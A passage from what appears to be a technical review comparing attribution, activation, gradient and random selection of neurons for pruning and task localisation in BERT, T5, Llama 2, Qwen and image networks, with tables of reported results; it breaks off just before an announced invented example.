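Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how much a random 20% of a model's neurons reveals about grammar and meaning. Their neurons are the coordinates of each layer's output, 9,984 in BERT-base counting the layer that first turns tokens into vectors. They trained a linear probe on all the neurons to label words in text, and ranked the neurons by the probe's weights. They then set all but 20% of the probe's inputs to zero, without retraining it.

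The four tasks were naming each word's part of speech, tagging its meaning (as a location or an event, for example), dividing sentences into phrases, and supertagging, which gives each word a detailed syntactic category. The models were BERT, XLNet (a transformer of similar size), the older recurrent model ELMo, and a transformer version of ELMo. Each cell shows the probe's accuracy with the top 20% of neurons, a random 20%, and the bottom 20%.

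| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90 / 28 / 17 | 92 / 58 / 45 | 92 / 48 / 21 | 83 / 31 / 16 |
| Meaning | 84 / 64 / 59 | 91 / 72 / 25 | 84 / 66 / 36 | 81 / 76 / 58 |
| Phrases | 89 / 76 / 67 | 89 / 75 / 47 | 88 / 79 / 48 | 83 / 70 / 64 |
| Supertagging | 75 / 71 / 59 | 76 / 64 / 62 | 71 / 68 / 67 | 68 / 41 / 30 |

Accuracy with all the neurons was always between 91% and 96%. The top neurons beat the random ones in all 16 cases, but the lead varied widely. In BERT, it was 62 points for parts of speech and 4 for supertagging. Someone who tested only supertagging might have concluded that the ranking was barely better than random selection. Durrani and colleagues attribute the high random scores to the information for complex tasks being spread over many neurons, which makes it redundant.

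The probe's accuracy probably understates what a random fifth contains, because its weights were fitted to the full set of inputs. But this test is easier than pruning, because BERT itself was left intact and the remaining neurons in the later layers still had the values that the complete model had computed.

The same four researchers looked for redundancy directly in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020). They grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens of text, kept one randomly chosen neuron from each group, and trained a new classifier on those. Removing 85% of BERT's neurons this way lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks only from 88.3% to 88.2%. For SST-2, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.8% with 1,404 neurons left.

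They report that 92% of XLNet's neurons are redundant. That figure seems to come from only the four word-labelling tasks, for which they kept 830 neurons on average. The average over all 11 tasks is about 1,514 neurons, a reduction of 85%, which is the same as in BERT.

The SST-2 groups had about seven members on average. If each had exactly seven, a random half of the neurons would miss a given group once in 128 draws and would lose only about 11 of the 1,404 groups. Real groups vary in size, and a group with only one neuron would be lost half the time. The members of a group are also not exact copies, since this grouping put neurons together even when their correlation was only about 0.3. The new classifier had to learn to use whichever neurons remained.

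Far fewer neurons are enough if they are well chosen. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons for SST-2 and reached 88.4% accuracy with 30 of BERT's 9,984 neurons, and 91.3% with 70 of XLNet's. These neurons came from models already fine-tuned on the task, so the 30 could encode a result that they could not have computed without the rest of BERT.

*DRPruning* (2024) offers some evidence that parts of larger models can substitute for one another. It reports that different pruning runs on Llama 2 removed different parts, and that the runs varied more in which intermediate FFN neurons they removed than in which whole layers. Perplexity did not differ significantly between the runs, which the paper attributes to interchangeable parameters.

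### Training after pruning

Even a set of components chosen for being unimportant can perform well after retraining. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine GLUE tasks, then removed attention heads and whole FFNs. They ranked these components by the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to a switch on each one, much like Mozer and Smolensky's switch on single units. They stopped just before performance fell below 90% of the full model's.

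The remaining components formed the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they drew random subnetworks of the same size and built "bad" ones from the removed components, adding some of the others at random where needed to match the size. They tested each subnetwork as it was, then restored its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The table shows scores before and after this retraining, averaged over five runs.

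| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.86 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.61 |

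(STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings. The others are accuracies.)

On SST-2, the good subnetwork led the random one by 15 points before retraining. After retraining, it trailed the random one by 2 points, and the bad subnetwork came within a point of it. Measuring only the final accuracy would have made the ranking look worthless, although the ranking had clearly identified the components that the fine-tuned model was using.

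The names "good" and "bad" exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Most good subnetworks kept more than half of the model, so the bad ones had to include some of the same components. If the good subnetwork keeps 60% of the components, the bad one consists of the 40% that were removed and another 20% from the good set. The good set was also unstable. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different starting point for the classifier, many of the surviving heads were different. Most components had low scores, and removing any of these would have worked about equally well.

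Sentiment is also an easy task to relearn. Prasanna and colleagues took a BERT with random weights and no pretraining, removed random components, and trained the rest on SST-2, where it reached an accuracy of 0.78. So retraining alone can produce much of the accuracy, whichever pretrained neurons remain.

### What a new prompt can repair

Prompt tuning can compensate much less, because the neurons' weights stay fixed. But in the BERT comparison, accuracy collapsed without retuning, so retuning evidently restored much of it.

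A new prompt can narrow the gap between two pruning methods. In an invented example, method X deletes neurons that together added 2.0 to the score for "positive" on every review, and method Y deletes neurons that together added 0.2. Neither set helped distinguish good reviews from bad ones. The model pruned by X answers "negative" almost every time and scores about 50%, while the model pruned by Y is barely affected. If a new prompt can raise the score for "positive" by a constant amount, both models return to the same accuracy.

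Retuning the prompt hides differences in how much damage each method did, although it cannot restore information about a review that none of the remaining neurons can compute. A tie in the BERT comparison after 50 epochs of retuning is therefore weak evidence that two rankings are equally good, but attribution's lead is more impressive because it remained after that training.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found that an informative ranking of neurons ended up doing about as well as random selection. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B for the single task of predicting the next token of Python files, then trained the remaining weights. Their loss-based attribution score agreed well with the measured effects of ablating single neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms.

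Removing the components with the lowest attribution scores did less damage at first than removing random ones. In one run, pruning removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers. After 5,365 training steps, the model pruned by attribution had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301.

Michaud and colleagues take the final tie as a sign that the skill is not confined to a set of "Python" neurons, at least not one that attribution can find. They may be right, but the tie alone doesn't establish this, because thousands of training steps could also have rebuilt what random pruning removed. The early gap shows that, before retraining, the model depended more on some components than on others.

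Other recent results fit this pattern. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares simple pruning by weight size with more elaborate criteria. The differences were large when the remaining weights were left unchanged, but when those weights were adjusted, the differences disappeared as models grew. With enough training, even starting from a pruned model loses its advantage. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a small model trained from scratch overtook a structurally pruned one when both used the same total amount of training text.

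### Where random selection breaks down

How much of a network can be removed at random depends on the task, the kind of unit removed and whether the network is retrained afterwards. Prasanna and colleagues also tested much smaller subnetworks, with roughly 10% to 30% of BERT's weights. After retraining, random selection still did well on the sentiment task SST-2, scoring 0.85 against 0.84 for the components that had survived in every run. It did much worse than those components on STS-B (0.12 against 0.80) and on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical (0.15 against 0.49).

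Dalvi and colleagues did find a point at which sentiment accuracy fell sharply. When they merged the groups further and kept one random neuron from each, SST-2 accuracy was 89.2% with 982 neurons but 56.5% with 778. Since 30 well-chosen neurons gave 88.4%, the choice of neurons matters a great deal once more than 90% are removed.

Random selection fails at a much smaller share removed when it removes individual weights instead of neurons. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) compares random pruning with repeatedly removing the smallest weights, with training in both cases. Random pruning performed nearly as well only when 10% to 20% of the weights were removed, if at all.

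*The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that random structured pruning is a strong baseline in newer language models, especially at low pruning rates. Grouping neurons at random and then pruning by the size of their activations performed about as well as gradient-based methods and was up to 50 times faster.

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) found that selecting neurons at random worked worse than selecting them by an activation score at every pruning rate from 5% to 35%. They pruned FFN neurons from four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, each specialised in mathematics or programming. The score compares a neuron's average absolute activation on the model's own task with its activation on general questions and dialogue. They removed the same share of neurons from every layer,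 so the score's advantage must come from which neurons it selects within each layer.

They compared the methods directly after pruning, which may be why the difference showed so early. The tasks are also less forgiving, because a solution to a mathematics problem can fail at any of many tokens, while BERT has to get only one word right. Even with selective pruning, removing 35% of the neurons lowered the larger model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 94.5% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 73.8%. Removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task reduced accuracy to zero.

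### A more sensitive test

Testing several pruning rates would show whether the activation and gradient rankings contain no useful information. The most informative rates are those at which random selection has begun to fail but a good ranking has not. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), an improved method gained only modestly over existing scores when it pruned 20% of the structures, but it gained 5.65 points over one of them on LLaMA2-7B when it pruned 50%. BERT on film reviews may need a much higher rate than 50%, given how well small random subnetworks relearned SST-2.

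The paper should report accuracy before retuning, judged by the two label words alone, alongside accuracy afterwards. Measuring it requires no training, so many random halves can be tested. If a ranking is no better than chance, the half it selects has a 1/(n + 1) probability of coming first against n random halves. That probability is one in four with three random draws, and 19 draws are needed to reach the usual 5% level.

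Each random draw should also take the same number of neurons from each layer as the ranking does, as Blalock and colleagues recommend. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) finds that some layers are more sensitive to pruning than others in several models, and concludes that pruning all layers equally can harm accuracy, especially at high rates. In *PALS* (2026), adjusting the rate for each layer lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 12.92 to 10.96 with half of the weights removed, but did not help Mistral-7B. Using gradients to set the rates worked worse than setting them at random. A gradient ranking of BERT could fail in the same way, which a comparison with layer-matched draws would reveal.

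*Efficient LLMs with AMP* (2025) recommends a further check for any pruning criterion, which is to reverse the ranking. On LLaMA-2 7B, random pruning did worse than pruning by the paper's ranking but better than pruning by the reverse. For BERT at 50%, reversing the ranking means keeping the neurons that a method would normally delete. If the half that the activation method deletes did clearly better than the half it keeps, the activation scores would contain information about importance, but in the wrong direction.

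## Do other experiments rank the methods in the same order?

In most other experiments, attribution found influential neurons better than activation did. Results were more mixed when activation was compared with random selection. A plain activation ranking did no better than chance in T5 and in one test on Llama 2. In image networks it was usually well above chance, and so were scores that compare a neuron's activation on different tasks. Only one of these studies ranked neurons by gradient alone, and the gradient clearly beat random selection. None of the studies ran all four methods from the BERT comparison on one model.

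### Image networks

When Molchanov and colleagues compared rankings with the measured effects of removing each feature map in 2016, activation times gradient did better within layers than average activation in all five combinations of network and dataset. Across layers, the result depended on whether they rescaled the scores in each layer, as it did for VGG-16 on birds. The other four combinations gave these rank correlations across all layers:

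| Network and images | Activation, raw | Activation × gradient, raw | Activation, rescaled | Activation × gradient, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A random ranking scored 0.0. With rescaling, the product is ahead every time. Without rescaling, activation is ahead on flowers, level with the product on birds and behind only on ImageNet. The BERT ranking runs across layers without rescaling, so one would not have predicted attribution's lead there from these figures.

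Attribution had a smaller advantage in the pruning experiments than the correlations suggest. Molchanov and colleagues removed feature maps from AlexNet one at a time on ImageNet, with 100 training updates between removals. Pruning by the product of activation and gradient beat random pruning by 1% to 10% at the same number of feature maps, but by only 0% to 4% at the same amount of computation.

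The 2016 formula also worked badly in some newer networks. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a new score on three networks trained on ImageNet. The new score puts a gate with the value 1 on each feature map and squares the slope of the loss with respect to that gate. The gate works like Mozer and Smolensky's switch, so the slope is again activation times gradient, added up over the feature map. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects across layers.

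| Score | VGG11 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, 2016 version | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Gate score, 2019 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Size of the weights | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. The researchers attribute the failure to the 2016 rescaling, which treats all layers as equally important. BERT also has a skip connection around every FFN, so rescaling its scores by layer might make the ranking worse.

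Where one measures the product also matters. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the gate score correlated at 0.92 with the measured effects when the gate came after batch normalisation, but at only 0.30 when it came before. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to a standard spread, so it probably undoes any small change in the gate and leaves a slope near zero. BERT should not have this problem, because it normalises each token's whole vector and so cannot undo a change in a single neuron.

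The same experiments offer some support for two of the suspected causes of the BERT result. The first is the treatment of signs. Optimal Brain Damage, an older score, uses the second derivative of the loss. Its squared values had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured effects in ResNet-18, but pruning by its signed values, as originally prescribed, worked poorly. The second suspected cause is that a plausible ranking can fail completely. In LeNet3, a small image classifier, removing the units with the smallest weights did as much damage as removing random units, averaged over 50 runs without retraining.

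### T5 without retraining

The T5 experiment by Yang and colleagues is the most similar to the BERT comparison, and its design rules out several explanations for attribution's lead. They used a T5-base model already fine-tuned on six tasks: SST-2, MRPC, CB, QNLI, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and RTE (whether one text follows from another). They tried ten pruning rates and removed the same share of neurons from every matrix they pruned. Attribution kept accuracy highest in most cases, ahead of random selection and absolute activation, which tied with each other.

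Every matrix lost the same share, so attribution's advantage cannot come from keeping more neurons in some layers than in others. A new prompt cannot have hidden or created the difference either, because the researchers retrained nothing. The T5 experiment also used signed attribution and absolute activation, the reverse of the BERT experiment. The product itself is therefore the most likely reason for attribution's advantage over activation, at least in T5. This evidence is limited because the same research group ran both experiments and published the T5 accuracies only as graphs. The results for random selection also varied a good deal, with an average standard deviation of about 2 percentage points on SST-2 and 4 to 6 on RTE.

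As a control, Yang and colleagues computed each neuron's attribution to randomly chosen non-label words instead of the correct label. Averaged over five draws of words, this ranking sometimes did about as well as the ranking based on the correct label, which makes the success of attribution harder to interpret. They suggest that even the wrong words bring in some useful gradient information.

If a neuron's attribution to an unrelated word predicts whether T5's sentiment predictions depend on that neuron, the score must partly reflect something more general. High-scoring neurons could be involved in processing this kind of text, or in producing any word. A method could therefore beat random selection without finding neurons specific to sentiment. The real labels did better in other cases, so the ranking is not entirely general. The BERT comparison has no unrelated-word control, but one would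 be easy to add by scoring the neurons for the logit of a word like "table".

Yang and colleagues also scored neurons without using the correct labels. They summed the absolute values of each neuron's attributions to every possible label. On SST-2, this worked about as well as using the correct labels when they pruned T5's encoder, which processes the text, and slightly worse when they pruned its decoder, which generates the answer. On QNLI, pruning the decoder worked better without the correct labels.

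The answers matter so little because, when a model divides all its probability between two labels, anything that raises one label's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. A neuron's attributions to the two labels then have the same absolute value, so it makes no difference which label is correct. This does not apply to the BERT score, which uses logits, because a neuron can raise both logits at once.

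Yang and colleagues also tested whether scores from one task work for another. They pruned T5 using scores from RTE or SST-2, then measured accuracy on QNLI. The RTE scores preserved QNLI accuracy well, and in the decoder they preserved it even better than QNLI's own scores. They conclude that the method preserves knowledge shared by related tasks, since RTE and QNLI both involve judging how two texts are related, while SST-2 involves classifying sentiment.

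But RTE and QNLI also have the same two labels, "entailment" and "not_entailment". Neurons that only help T5 write these words would score highly on both tasks, which could explain why the scores transferred best in the decoder. A better test would reword one task's labels so that the tasks shared no answer words. Oddly, a related task gave a better ranking than the task itself, perhaps because the differences between good rankings are small compared with the noise in the scores.

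### Single facts in BERT

Activation and attribution differ much more when the aim is to find a few neurons in BERT. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They worked with the intermediate FFN neurons of BERT-base and wrote each fact as a fill-in-the-blank sentence in about nine wordings. For each wording, they scored the neurons by integrated gradients with 20 steps and kept those with at least a fifth of the highest score. They discarded neurons that were kept for too few of the wordings. The baseline followed the same procedure but used each neuron's activation as its score.

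| | Attribution | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the probability of the correct answer, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the probability of the correct answer, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |

About half of the neurons chosen by activation are the same for facts with nothing in common. Those neurons also respond to almost any text. Their average activation was 2.47 on texts that mentioned both halves of the fact (such as Ireland and Dublin), 2.31 on texts that mentioned only the first half, and 2.24 on random texts. For the neurons chosen by attribution, the averages were 0.49, 0.02 and −0.02.

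This is the best direct evidence for one of the suspected causes of the BERT result. Like neuron A in the earlier invented examples, some neurons in BERT are always highly active but have little influence on the answer, and an activation ranking puts them at the top. However, the evidence covers only the very top of the ranking, and half of BERT contains thousands of other neurons.

The 29% drop is the combined effect of ablating about four of the highest-scoring neurons. Some drop was almost certain. Dai and colleagues change only one neuron along the path of integration, so each score already equals the effect of ablating that neuron. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, because the score does not measure what happens above a neuron's normal value.

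Dai and colleagues did not include random neurons in their comparison. Four random neurons out of 36,864 would probably have very little effect. If so, selecting neurons by activation would again do about as well as selecting them at random.

### A search engine's ranking model

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, compared attribution with a matched random baseline. Their model was MonoBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They treated the outputs of all its linear transformations as neurons, in the attention parts as well as the FFNs. They scored these neurons with a form of integrated gradients whose path runs in 100 steps from an input of padding tokens to the real query and passage. They computed separate scores for the answers "relevant" and "non-relevant".

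They then set up to 1% of the neurons to zero, without retraining, and had MonoBERT reorder about 20 passages per query. They scored each ranking by nDCG@10, which is high when the relevant passages come near the top of the first ten. They tested on MS MARCO, the web-search collection used to fine-tune the model, and on LoTTE, which covers five other subject areas.

| The 1% of neurons set to zero | Loss on MS MARCO | Loss on LoTTE |
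|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution to "non-relevant" | 52% | 48% |
| Highest attribution to "relevant" | 9% | 9% |
| Highest average of the two | 37% | 34% |
| Random | under 1% | under 1% |

The random sets had the same number of neurons in each layer as the sets chosen by attribution, and the results are averages over 50 draws. Attribution's advantage over chance must therefore come from choosing the right neurons within layers.

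The size of the advantage depends heavily on the answer used for scoring. Removing the neurons for "non-relevant" did over five times as much damage as removing those for "relevant", which had no statistically significant effect on any test collection. Vast and colleagues also built sets of only the neurons that ranked highly on every dataset. Removing the set for "relevant" hardly changed the results on LoTTE, but these sets contain fewer neurons, which could explain some of the difference.

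Random removal did almost no harm because it removed at most 1% of the neurons. The study shows that attribution can find the few neurons that matter most, but it has no activation or gradient baseline and does not test whether the ranking is accurate for lower-ranked neurons.

### Multiple-choice questions in Llama 2

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) found the same order as in BERT by one measure but not by another. They asked Llama-2-7B multiple-choice questions on six school subjects and in six languages, and selected about 13 to 15 neurons per question on average. They compared selecting neurons at random, by highest activation, with an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' attribution, and with their own method, QRNCA.

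QRNCA starts from attribution and marks down neurons that turn up for many different questions. It multiplies each neuron's attribution by

log(number of questions / (number of questions that selected the neuron + 1)).

It also discards any neuron selected by more than 30% of the questions. Many of the discarded neurons promoted punctuation, common words or the option letters. A neuron that promotes the letter "B" has a high attribution whenever B is the right answer, whatever the subject. The random words in the T5 experiment also gave reason to suspect that attribution partly finds neurons that produce answers in general.

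The next table shows the effect of setting the selected neurons to zero. The ratio is the change in the probability of the correct answer on the question used to select the neurons, divided by the change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affected their own question no more than unrelated ones. The other columns give the share of answers that switched between right and wrong.

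| Selection | Ratio, subjects | Answers switched, subjects | Ratio, languages | Answers switched, languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 | 0.3% | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Activation | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Attribution | 1.0 | 3.8% | 1.8 | 16.0% |
| QRNCA | 5.6 | 18.2% | 36.0 | 24.8% |

On the school subjects, attribution was far better than activation at switching Llama's answers, and activation was no better than random selection. But attribution's ratio was no better than activation's, because the neurons it found affected unrelated questions just as much. The BERT comparison measured accuracy only on the task itself, so it could not show whether the neurons also affected unrelated questions.

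QRNCA's ratios are high partly because it is designed to remove the neurons that different questions share. Its larger number of switched answers is better evidence that it also improves the selection of neurons. Chen and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions in experiments on another model, Mistral-7B.

### A gradient ranking that beats random selection

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) report the clearest disagreement with the BERT result. They selected 5% of the FFN neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat (17,613 neurons) for each of eight tasks, including sentiment in tweets, news topics and questions about a passage. They then multiplied these neurons' activations by 0 or 0.05, choosing the better value for each task, without retraining the model. Each prompt included five solved examples before the question.

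They compared five ways to select the neurons:

- Random selection.
- PV, which takes the neurons that change least when the model is trained on the task.
- LAPE, which looks at how unevenly a neuron's activity is distributed.
- GV, which takes the neurons with the largest gradients over all tokens.
- CGVST, their own method, which uses gradients only at special tokens, such as the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

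They had found that adding noise at the special tokens disturbed the answers more than adding it elsewhere. The table gives average accuracy on the task used for selection and on the other seven tasks.

| Selection | Same task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons inhibited | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Random | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| PV | 53.8% | 47.7% |
| LAPE (activation) | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| GV (gradient) | 36.1% | 39.8% |
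| CGVST | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Both the activation method (LAPE) and the gradient method (GV) found neurons that matter far more than random ones. On sentiment, accuracy was 68.8% before any neurons were inhibited, 69.4% with random neurons inhibited, 59.6% with those chosen by LAPE and 47.9% with those chosen by GV.

However, this gradient is not the one in the BERT comparison. An intermediate neuron in Llama 2 multiplies two numbers to get its activation,

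h = SiLU(a) × u,

where a and u are two weighted sums of the token's vector and SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. Song and colleagues used the gradients of the weights that produce a. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a is g × u × SiLU′(a), where g is the gradient for the activation h. It therefore contains u, one of the two factors of the activation, and is already part of the way towards an attribution score.

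It also avoids arbitrary units, because rescaling the neuron through u leaves g × u unchanged. BERT's plain gradient has neither advantage, so GV's success is consistent with the plain gradient's failure in BERT. Song and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues for GV, but the original method used integrated gradients. The comparison includes no score that multiplies the full activation by its gradient.

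The damage was also not very specific to the target task. Inhibiting the neurons LAPE chose lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on the target task and by 21.5 points on the others. With CGVST, accuracy on sentiment fell to 3.3%, far below chance, so the model must usually have stopped giving either label. In one example it wrote fluently about pop stars instead of classifying a tweet. CGVST may have found neurons that make the model answer in the required form, which would make sense given where it measures the gradients. Inhibiting the sentiment neurons also reduced emotion classification to 12% of its normal accuracy, while a task on matching medical questions kept 62% of its accuracy.

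The methods ranked in a different order when Song and colleagues multiplied the same neurons' activations by 1.5 or 2, hoping to improve accuracy. On average, no method improved on the original 56.8%. Random selection came closest with 55.5%, followed by CGVST with 54.0%, LAPE with 48.8% and GV with 46.8%. Increasing a neuron's activation may not improve accuracy, even if the task depends on that neuron.

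All these experiments judge a selection by what happens when the selected neurons change, because nobody knows the right selection in advance. To address this, Chang, Thomason and Jia's *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024) compares methods for finding the neurons behind memorised text on two benchmarks, one of which has a known correct location. The other deletes the neurons that each method selects. According to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to a memorised passage, but deleting them often affected other memorised passages.

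### Activation compared with other tasks

The activation score with which Siam and colleagues beat random selection in their mathematics and programming models is

S = (μ_target − μ_distractor) / σ,

where μ_target is the neuron's average absolute activation on the model's own task, μ_distractor is the average on other text (questions about passages, and everyday dialogue), and σ is the standard deviation over all the prompts. They used 800 prompts from each dataset. Three invented neurons show how this differs from a plain activation ranking.

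| | Average on target | Average on distractors | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron X | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Neuron Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Neuron Z | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1 |

Ranking by activation on the target task gives the order X, Z, Y, while ranking by S gives Y, X, Z. The subtraction removes the advantage X gets from being active on everything, like the neurons that activation selected in Dai and colleagues' study. Dividing by σ removes the effect of each neuron's arbitrary scale, because multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant multiplies all three quantities by that constant and leaves S the same.

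Siam and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the score. If two neurons have the same spread, one with averages of 0.5 and 0.8 gets the same score as one with averages of 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is much more active on the target task. The model may need neurons like the first for both kinds of text, but the score marks them for removal.

Selection by S beat two random selections in each of the four models. If the models can be treated as independent, a ranking no better than chance would do this about once in 81 times. Testing several pruning rates adds less evidence than separate experiments would, because the neurons removed at 5% are also removed at 10%.

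When Siam and colleagues reversed the ranking and removed the highest-scoring neurons first, the models nearly failed after losing 5% of their neurons, and accuracy fell to zero at 10%. Removing the 10% with the lowest scores lowered the larger mathematics model's accuracy by only about two points.

A pruned model may also fail because it has lost neurons that every task needs. To check this, Siam and colleagues compared the pruned models' answers to 200 passage questions and 200 dialogue prompts with those of the unpruned model. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of neurons left these answers relatively stable, although accuracy on the target task was almost zero. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons changed the answers more than random or reverse pruning did. The two ends of the ranking therefore affect different tasks, which is stronger evidence of specialisation than a drop on the target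 task alone. However, the test measures how similar the answers are to the unpruned model's, not whether they are correct, and it uses the same two kinds of distractor text that were used to calculate the scores.

Removing neurons damaged the models even when target accuracy stayed high. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model looped in 99.7% of its answers, although many of these gave a correct solution first. Some of the neurons that S rates as irrelevant to mathematics evidently help the model end its answers.

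Siam and colleagues did not test gradient or attribution scores, so their result contradicts the claim that activation scores are no better than chance, but not the claim that attribution is better than activation. They also report no fine-tuning of the randomly pruned models, so random selection might have caught up after retraining, as it did in several of the earlier pruning experiments.

### Why the orders differ

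In the last column, > means "did better than" and ≈ means "did about as well as".

| Study | Model | Neurons or feature maps changed in the test | Retraining before the comparison | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT comparison | BERT-base | Lowest-ranked 50% removed | Prompt retrained | Attribution > random, with activation and gradient no better than random |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016 | VGG-16, AlexNet | Each feature map removed in turn | None | Attribution > activation within layers, mixed across layers without rescaling |
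| Molchanov and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-101, DenseNet-201, VGG11 | Each feature map removed in turn | None | Gate score > 2016 attribution score |
| Yang and colleagues, T5 | T5-base | Lowest-ranked share of each matrix removed | None | Attribution > activation ≈ random |
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base | About 4 set to zero or doubled | None | Attribution > activation |
| Vast and colleagues | MonoBERT | Highest-ranked 1% or fewer set to zero | None | Attribution > random |
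| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 13 to 15 set to zero or doubled | None | Attribution > activation ≈ random, by answers switched |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 5% inhibited | None | CGVST > gradient > activation (LAPE) > random |
| Siam and colleagues | Qwen2.5, four models | Lowest-ranked 5% to 35% removed | None | Activation compared with other tasks > random |

The language-model results divide most clearly by how activation was scored. Four experiments ranked neurons by how active they are on the task: the BERT comparison, T5, single facts in BERT, and the multiple-choice questions in Llama 2. Activation did no better than random selection in three of them, and in the fourth, which had no random baseline, it found neurons with almost no influence. LAPE and Siam and colleagues' score measure how a neuron's activity varies, and both did clearly better than chance.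 Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless ranking, which compares activations between labels, also fits this pattern. So a neuron's activation may be informative about a task, but only when compared with its activation on everything else.

Retraining is a weaker explanation. In the table, only the BERT comparison retrained anything before comparing the methods, and the retraining could have hidden a small advantage for activation or gradient. But activation also tied with random selection in T5, where nothing was retrained.

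The share of neurons changed also matters. Tests that change a few highly ranked neurons depend only on the extreme scores, while deleting half of BERT's neurons depends on telling apart thousands of them near the middle of the ranking. A gradient ranking could put the right neurons at the top and still be close to random around the 50% mark. Of the studies here, only the BERT comparison tested a plain gradient, so we can't tell from the table whether it fails in general.

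The way answers are scored probably exaggerates some of the gaps between methods. Llama and Qwen have to write out an answer, and a model that doesn't follow the format or never reaches a solution scores zero, even if it could still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The retrained prompt in the BERT comparison should largely prevent this.

A further experiment could test Siam and colleagues' score on BERT itself, with news stories as the distractor text. If that score beat random selection at 50% while the plain activation sum did not, then neurons that are active on any text probably caused the original tie.

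## Do the selected neurons belong to the task?

With a retrained prompt, BERT can judge film reviews using half of its FFN neurons, but this doesn't show that it judges sentiment in those particular neurons. The term "task neurons" can imply four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test | Result in the BERT comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The model can do the task with this set alone | Delete all the other neurons | Nearly met at 50%, with a new prompt |
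| Necessary | The model fails without this set | Delete the set | No test |
| Specific | The set matters more for this task than for others | Use the set for another task | No test |
| Unique | No other set of this size works as well | Compare many sets of the same size | Attribution's half beat a few others |

The selected half of BERT's neurons is enough for the task only with a new prompt, since accuracy collapsed when Yang and colleagues pruned the model without retuning the prompt. There is little evidence on whether this is the only half that would work. A different sample of 20 reviews might have led to a different half that worked just as well.

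### Swapping neurons between tasks

A set that contains most of a model's neurons can't belong to one task alone. In *Skeleton*, the search for a pruning rate left 63.3% of the neurons for SST-2 and 61.7% for IMDB. Two sets of these sizes must share at least 25% of all the candidate neurons, or about 11,500, and would share about 39% if they were unrelated. Many of the retained neurons may be needed for every task, for example to recognise English phrases or produce a plausible word at the mask.

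Swapping the sets would show how much of attribution's advantage is specific to the task. One would select half of BERT with film reviews and another half with news stories, then train prompts for both tasks on both halves. The accuracies here are invented:

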